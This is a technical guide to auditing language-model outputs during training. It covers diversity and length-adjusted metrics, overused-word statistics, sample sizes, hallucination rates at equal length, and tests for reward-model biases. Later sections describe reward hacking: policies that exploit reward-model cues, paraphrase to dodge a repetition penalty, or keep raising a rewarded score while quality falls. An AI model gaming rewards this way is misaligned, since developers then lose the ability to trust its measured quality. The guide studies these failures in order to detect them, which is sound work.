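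Some settings are easy to miss. In the experiments in *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), one Qwen model's default configuration included a repetition penalty, which affected every text it generated. Srivastava also mentions a model whose vocabulary seemed to collapse quickly, which other researchers traced to software that had reused the same random numbers across requests.

Several human texts per input are necessary because people describe the same thing in different ways. Shetty and colleagues used BLEU to score each caption of a picture against the other four. The average was 0.20 for five human captions and 0.78 for five captions the model generated with beam search. A fair comparison of vocabulary also has to use the same number of human and model texts per input, because more texts contain more different words. The human captions contained 3,347 different words with one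 caption per image and 7,253 with all five.

### Simple counts

| Measure | Formula | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | words ÷ texts | A few texts that ran to the maximum length can raise the average |
| Adjective rate | 100 × adjectives ÷ words | Tagging software makes more mistakes on garbled text |
| Unique-word count | different words in the whole set | It grows with the number and length of the texts |
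| Distinct-n | different n-grams ÷ all n-grams | It falls as the sample gets longer |
| Repeated n-grams | 1 − distinct-n, calculated within each text | It misses a phrase that returns with one word changed |
| Broken endings | texts ending in a preposition, conjunction or determiner ÷ texts | It misses endings such as "area area", and counts some correct sentences |

Distinct-n falls with length because every extra word raises the total, but only a new word raises the number of different ones. Psychologists studying children's speech ran into this problem decades ago. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by the number of different words one would expect in a random sample of the same length:

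$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here *N* is the number of distinct words, *C* is the total number of words and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. In a test on ten dialogue systems, the adjustment raised the score's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the adjusted score independent of length, which is too strong. The formula assumes that all words are equally common. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number of different words in a sample of 1,000 is 984, so the formula hardly corrects short samples. Real text repeats words like "the" and "of" far more often than the formula assumes. Liu and colleagues themselves found that the score still fell with length on Twitter posts. Taking the same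 number of words from each model is a simpler safeguard.

Two measures of variety can give opposite results. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds and compared the first and last models. The last model used 24% fewer different words in samples of 13,000 words, and 43% fewer in longer samples. But within windows of 100 words, the share of different words rose from 0.746 to 0.841. The last model had lost rare words, but it also used the most common ones less often.

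A family of measures called Rényi entropies separates these effects:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

Here *p_i* is word *i*'s share of the text. With α at 0, the formula depends only on how many different words there are. With α at 2, it measures how unlikely two randomly drawn words are to match, so common words matter most. In Srivastava's 13,000-word samples, the measure with α at 2 rose by 0.91 bits, so the chance of a match fell by almost half.

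Srivastava recommends reporting several values of α together with a separate measure of quality. The quality measure is needed because training on human text sometimes made the vocabulary smaller and word use more even while the model got better at predicting real text. Those changes alone are therefore not a sign of damage.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends measuring repetition across many texts with three scores that overlap little. The first is the rate at which long n-grams recur in different texts. The second, Self-BLEU, scores each text against the rest of the set. The third is the compression ratio, a file's original size divided by its compressed size, which is higher for repetitive text. The compression ratio also depends on text length, so *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compared only human and machine texts of similar length.

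### Two checkpoints compared

Suppose an early checkpoint, A, and a later one, B, each describe three photographs. Checkpoint A writes:

- a brown dog sleeps on a sofa
- a bus is parked on a street
- a woman eats pizza at a table

Checkpoint B writes:

- a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa with a cat
- a white bus is parked on a wet street with a
- a young woman eats pizza at a wooden table with a

There is no cat in the photograph. The last column repeats the calculation for B with each caption cut to seven words, the length of A's captions.

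| Measure | A | B | B, first seven words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Adjectives per 100 words | 4.8 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Broken endings | 2 fewer than B (0 of 3) | 2 of 3 | – |
| Captions with an invented object | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

B uses more different words, 22 compared with 15, and its distinct-1 score is lower only because its text is longer. The rise in adjectives remains when texts of equal length are compared, so it is a real change in style. Adjectives rose sixfold per caption but less than fourfold per hundred words.

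Cutting the captions also removes the invented cat. The shorter comparison is fair to both checkpoints but covers only the beginnings of B's captions, so both versions of the calculation are useful. Three captions are far too few to establish any of these differences.

### Finding overused words

These counts don't identify which words have become more common. Shetty and colleagues divided an n-gram's count in the generated captions by the count expected from the training captions:

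$$\text{count ratio}=\frac{c}{m\cdot N_{\text{generated}}/N_{\text{training}}}$$

Here *c* is the n-gram's count in the generated captions, *m* is its count in the training captions, and the two *N*s are the numbers of captions in those two sets. An n-gram that occurs 830 times in 415,000 training captions should occur about 10 times in 5,000 new ones. If it occurs 20 times, the ratio is 2.

Shetty and colleagues also calculated the ratios for human captions of the test images, to see how much the ratios vary without a machine. The human ratios clustered around 1, while the ordinary captioner overused n-grams that were already frequent and underused the rest. The ratio is unstable for rare n-grams. With an expected count of 10, chance alone often produces ratios anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6.

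A better score takes this uncertainty into account. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed one for studying political conflict. It compares the log-odds of a word in two sets of texts and divides the difference by its standard deviation:

$$\delta=\log\frac{y_1+\alpha}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha}-\log\frac{y_2+\alpha}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha}$$

$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1+\alpha}+\frac{1}{y_2+\alpha}}}$$

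The word occurs *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words of one set and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words of the other. The prior α is an imaginary count added to both counts, and α₀ is the sum of the priors for every word in the vocabulary. The prior can be the same small number for every word or come from the word's frequency in a large background collection. An online guide, *3.2 Weighted log odds ratio*, explains the method but divides by the variance in its last formula, which greatly exaggerates the scores of common words.

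Another option is local mutual information, which Dessì and colleagues used to find the words typical of human and machine captions. A word's score is *O* log(*O*/*E*), where *O* is its count in one set and *E* is the count expected if it were equally common in both.

The table applies three scores to invented counts from two samples of 50,000 words, with a prior of 1.

| Word | Count before | Count after | Ratio after adding 1 to each count | *z* | Local mutual information |
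|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinghy | 0 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| colourful | 200 | 400 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 115 |
| a | 5,000 | 5,200 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 101 |

The ratio ranks "dinghy" first based on four occurrences. Local mutual information scores a 4% rise in "a" almost as high as a doubling of "colourful". This bias towards frequent words appears in Dessì and colleagues' results, where the most typical word was "a" for the machine captions and "the" for the human captions. The *z*-score gives the most sensible order here, but it treats every occurrence as independent, so one text that repeats "colourful" 50 times can produce a high score by itself.

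Counting the texts that contain a word avoids this problem. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) compares the share of human and machine texts in which each word occurs. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) does the same within a window of 12 tokens per text, which also removes the effect of length. It ranks words by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, and notes that many of the top-ranked words are extremely rare in human text. Also calculating the difference between the shares shows which changes readers will see often.

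Topic words can also rank high, as "radar" did in Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama models. Using the same inputs for both models reduces this problem. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) also calculates *z* separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower value, so a word has to stand out on both to rank high.

### How many outputs to compare

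Rare words require large samples. Suppose a word appears in a share *p*₁ of the starting model's outputs and *p*₂ of the checkpoint's. The number of outputs needed from each model is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of outputs requires about 23,500 outputs per model. The word would then appear in about 24 outputs from one model and 47 from the other. With 1,000 outputs per model, the expected counts are one and two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

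Larger changes take far fewer outputs to detect. About 1,060 outputs per model are enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000 per model, so a developer could easily miss a doubling that users of a popular assistant would eventually notice.

These figures apply to a word chosen in advance. Someone who tests 10,000 unchanged words at the 5% level can expect about 500 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by 10,000 corrects for this, but detecting a doubling from 0.1% of outputs then takes about 87,500 outputs per model. Searching one batch of outputs for suspicious words and testing only those on a fresh batch usually needs fewer outputs.

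The formula also assumes independent outputs. Twenty answers to one prompt about folklore may all mention goblins, so they provide less information than one answer to each of 20 different prompts.

When both models respond to the same inputs, a paired test can compare their outputs input by input. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, compared invented objects in two models' captions of 400 images. They took the difference between the models for each image, randomly reversed the signs of these differences 10,000 times, and checked how often the resulting average was at least as far from zero as the observed one. This test works for nearly any measure that gives a value for each text.

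### Comparing whole distributions

A single number can also summarise how far the entire vocabulary has moved. If *P* and *Q* are the word frequencies of two sets of texts and *M* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for sets with no word in common. Plain KL divergence becomes infinite if one set contains a word that the other lacks. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Two samples from the same source never have exactly the same frequencies, so the divergence is above zero even without drift. Comparing two halves of the human texts gives this baseline, provided that each half is as large as the samples from the models.

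Perplexity uses word order as well. An outside language model, which had no part in the training, assigns a probability *q* to each of the text's *N* words given the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good. Suppose a text has eight words with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives a perplexity of 10. If the text then repeats those words and the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.5, perplexity falls to about 4.5. Dull text also has low perplexity, which is why training with a language-model reward removed some of the adjectives from Lee and colleagues' translations. The perplexity of human texts for the same inputs is a better target than the lowest possible value.

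MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two sets of texts by more than their words. A language model first turns every text into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors from both sets into groups. *P* and *Q* are now the shares of human and machine texts in each group. For every mixture *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, with λ between 0 and 1, the method plots the point

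$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R)},\;e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R)}\right)$$

where *c* is a fixed scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is near 1 when the two sets fall into the groups in similar proportions, and lower when the machine texts include kinds that people rarely write or leave out kinds that they often write.

A MAUVE score depends on the language model, the number of groups and the number of texts used to compute it, so scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. The score also doesn't depend on which text belongs to which input. Shuffling a model's captions among the photographs they describe wouldn't change the score, although most of the captions would then be false.

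### Checking faithfulness at equal length

The other text statistics are also computed without the input, so an audit needs at least one measure that uses it. CHAIR's object matching works for captions, an entailment classifier works for summaries, and question answering works for both.

Each method misses some errors, and object matching can also match words incorrectly. For example, Rohrbach and colleagues had to stop CHAIR from counting "hot dog" as a mention of a dog.

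CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length, because each additional object is another chance to make a mistake. If each object independently has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with four objects has a 19% chance of containing at least one invention, and a caption with eight has a 34% chance, even though the captioner is equally reliable per object.

Two experiments show how large the effect is. Sandhu and colleagues changed only the maximum length of captions from LLaVA, a vision-language model. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) did the same with their own baseline in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. Recall is the share of objects in the picture that the captions mention.

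| Experiment | Maximum tokens | Words per caption | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% | – |
| | 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% | – |
| | 128 | 84.2 | 51.2% | 17.9% | – |
| Xing and colleagues | 64 | 54.9 | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% |
| | 512 | 97.2 | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% |

In both experiments, the share of objects that were invented also rose, so the later objects were less reliable than the earlier ones. Switching from CHAIR's per-caption score to its per-object score therefore doesn't remove the effect of length.

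A reward can thus appear to reduce hallucination by shortening captions, or to increase it by lengthening them. Sandhu and colleagues' method for reducing hallucination cut the share of captions with an invented object from 37.0% to 23.0%, but it also cut the average length from 61.1 words to 29.6 and recall from 78% to 70%. They still found an improvement when they set the same maximum length for both models but, as they acknowledge, this doesn't make the captions equally long. With a 64-token maximum, captions averaged 27.9 words with their method and 49.5 without it.

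With a maximum of 128 tokens, their method produced captions averaging 43.7 words, and 21.5% of them had an invented object. The original model's captions averaged 49.5 words, and 28.0% had one. At these closer lengths, the gap is 6.5 points instead of 14, so the method probably does help, but much of the 14-point improvement seems to come from writing shorter captions.

Cutting every caption after the same number of words gives a stricter comparison, as in the example with the cat. Another correction is to count invented objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does:

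$$100\cdot\frac{\text{invented objects in all captions}}{\text{tokens in all captions}}$$

This rate falls if a model pads its captions with remarks about the atmosphere, which name no objects. Using it also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly through a response, but *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that invented objects become more common later on. That paper suggests that the growing context may be a deeper cause than length. Either way, the fairest comparison uses the same stretch of text from both models and also reports recall, so that a model can't score well by saying little.

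### From drift to its cause

A change that appears during training could come from the reward, the algorithm or the data. Three tests narrow down the cause, each providing stronger evidence than the last.

The cheapest test is a paired reward audit, the method that OpenAI used for goblins. It collects several outputs for each prompt, divides them into those with the feature and those without, and averages the difference in reward over the prompts:

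$$D=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bigl(\bar r_{\text{with}}(x)-\bar r_{\text{without}}(x)\bigr)$$

*X* contains only prompts that have outputs of both kinds. Even for the same prompt, the two kinds of output can differ in other ways. For example, longer outputs are more likely to contain any given word, so a reward that favours length will seem to favour the word. Matching the outputs for length helps with that particular problem.

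The size of *D* matters as well as its sign, because training with a weak KL penalty can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in frequency. An audit should therefore report the average difference, the number of prompts and the weight of the KL penalty.

The second test is to change only the feature and score the text again, as Peng and colleagues did with "not X, but Y". If replacing a word consistently lowers the score, the reward model responds to the word itself or to its fit with the sentence. Some reward models may also penalise any slightly awkward edit, so it helps to replace an unrelated word in the same reply and compare the change in score.

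An edit test shows what the reward favours, but the feature might have spread for another reason. The third test therefore repeats the training without the suspect reward, keeping the starting model, prompts and settings the same. Several runs are needed both with and without that reward because random variation between runs can be large.

Removing one of several rewards also weakens the total reward relative to the KL penalty, so the new policy may stay closer to the starting model in every respect, including ones unrelated to the removed reward. Comparing the runs at checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model reduces this problem. A further run with a constant reward shows how much drift the algorithm produces by itself.

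### Tools for finding reward-model biases

The first two tests require a suspect. Several recent methods look for suspects in the reward model itself, before or during training.

The most direct way to find the words a reward model prefers is to score its whole vocabulary. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives a reward model each token as a complete response to a prompt and lists the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The preferred words differed systematically between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even when the researchers trained both on the same preference data. A developer who changes the base model should therefore repeat the search. However, a word that scores well as a complete answer may not raise the score of a paragraph containing it.

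*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) takes the opposite approach and starts from a short list of likely biases. It built pairs of answers that differ in one feature and compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with people's. The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. They disagreed with people about vagueness and jargon more than half the time. Further training on edited pairs reduced the average discrepancy by only 6.9%, so these biases seem harder to remove than to find.

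*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a model to propose explanations for why one answer outscored another, then keeps those that survive tests on edited answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six potential ways to exploit the score, mostly by making an answer look more complete, professional or credible. Training three reward models on examples aimed at such cues improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. A sample of 50 pairs is enough to find common biases but would probably miss one involving a rare word.

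These methods depend heavily on the editing instructions. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) prints a prompt for making a language model change one attribute of an answer and nothing else, but the prompt also requires the edited answer to be better than a competing one. This requirement helps find real improvements that the reward model fails to credit. When testing whether a reward model favors a word such as "goblin", the edit should leave quality unchanged, because otherwise a higher score could reflect a better answer.

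In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the best available, and still found known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether their style resembled a particular model's. A simple correction to the reward model's internal representation reduced some of these biases but not others.

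### Why a rewarded measure stops being a good test

Developers who know that a measure detects a fault may want to add it to the reward. This often helps, as the grammar head did for CLIP-trained captions, but the measure then becomes weaker evidence that the fault has gone. Suppose they penalize repeated four-word runs. The policy can lower its repetition score by repeating itself in different words, such as following "on a red sofa" with "on a crimson couch", just as much as by writing better sentences.

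The measure was informative because good scores usually went with good writing in texts that had not been optimised for it. Training selects the texts with the best scores, including any that score well but are badly written. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments with stories, scores on a single rewarded criterion kept rising after overall quality had begun to fall.

Their paper also gives a way to check whether a judge is still useful. Take two outputs from the current policy for the same prompt, and let the judge pick one. If the outputs differ in quality by |Δ| and the judge picks the better one with probability *q*, the expected gain over picking at random is

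$$\text{gain}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\bigr]$$

If two outputs differ in quality by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, using its choices improves average quality by 0.05 over choosing at random. This gain shrinks to zero if the outputs become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.02, and further training on its choices makes the outputs worse. People have to supply the quality ratings for this check, and the outputs must come from the latest checkpoint, because a judge that was accurate on the starting model's texts may fail on the new ones.

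Developers can keep some measures out of the reward and use them only for testing. These measures become less reliable if developers repeatedly use them to choose checkpoints or settings, because that also optimises for them, though much more weakly than training does. Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem if the measure itself is flawed. A different measure, or a new comparison by human readers, is more likely to reveal the flaw.
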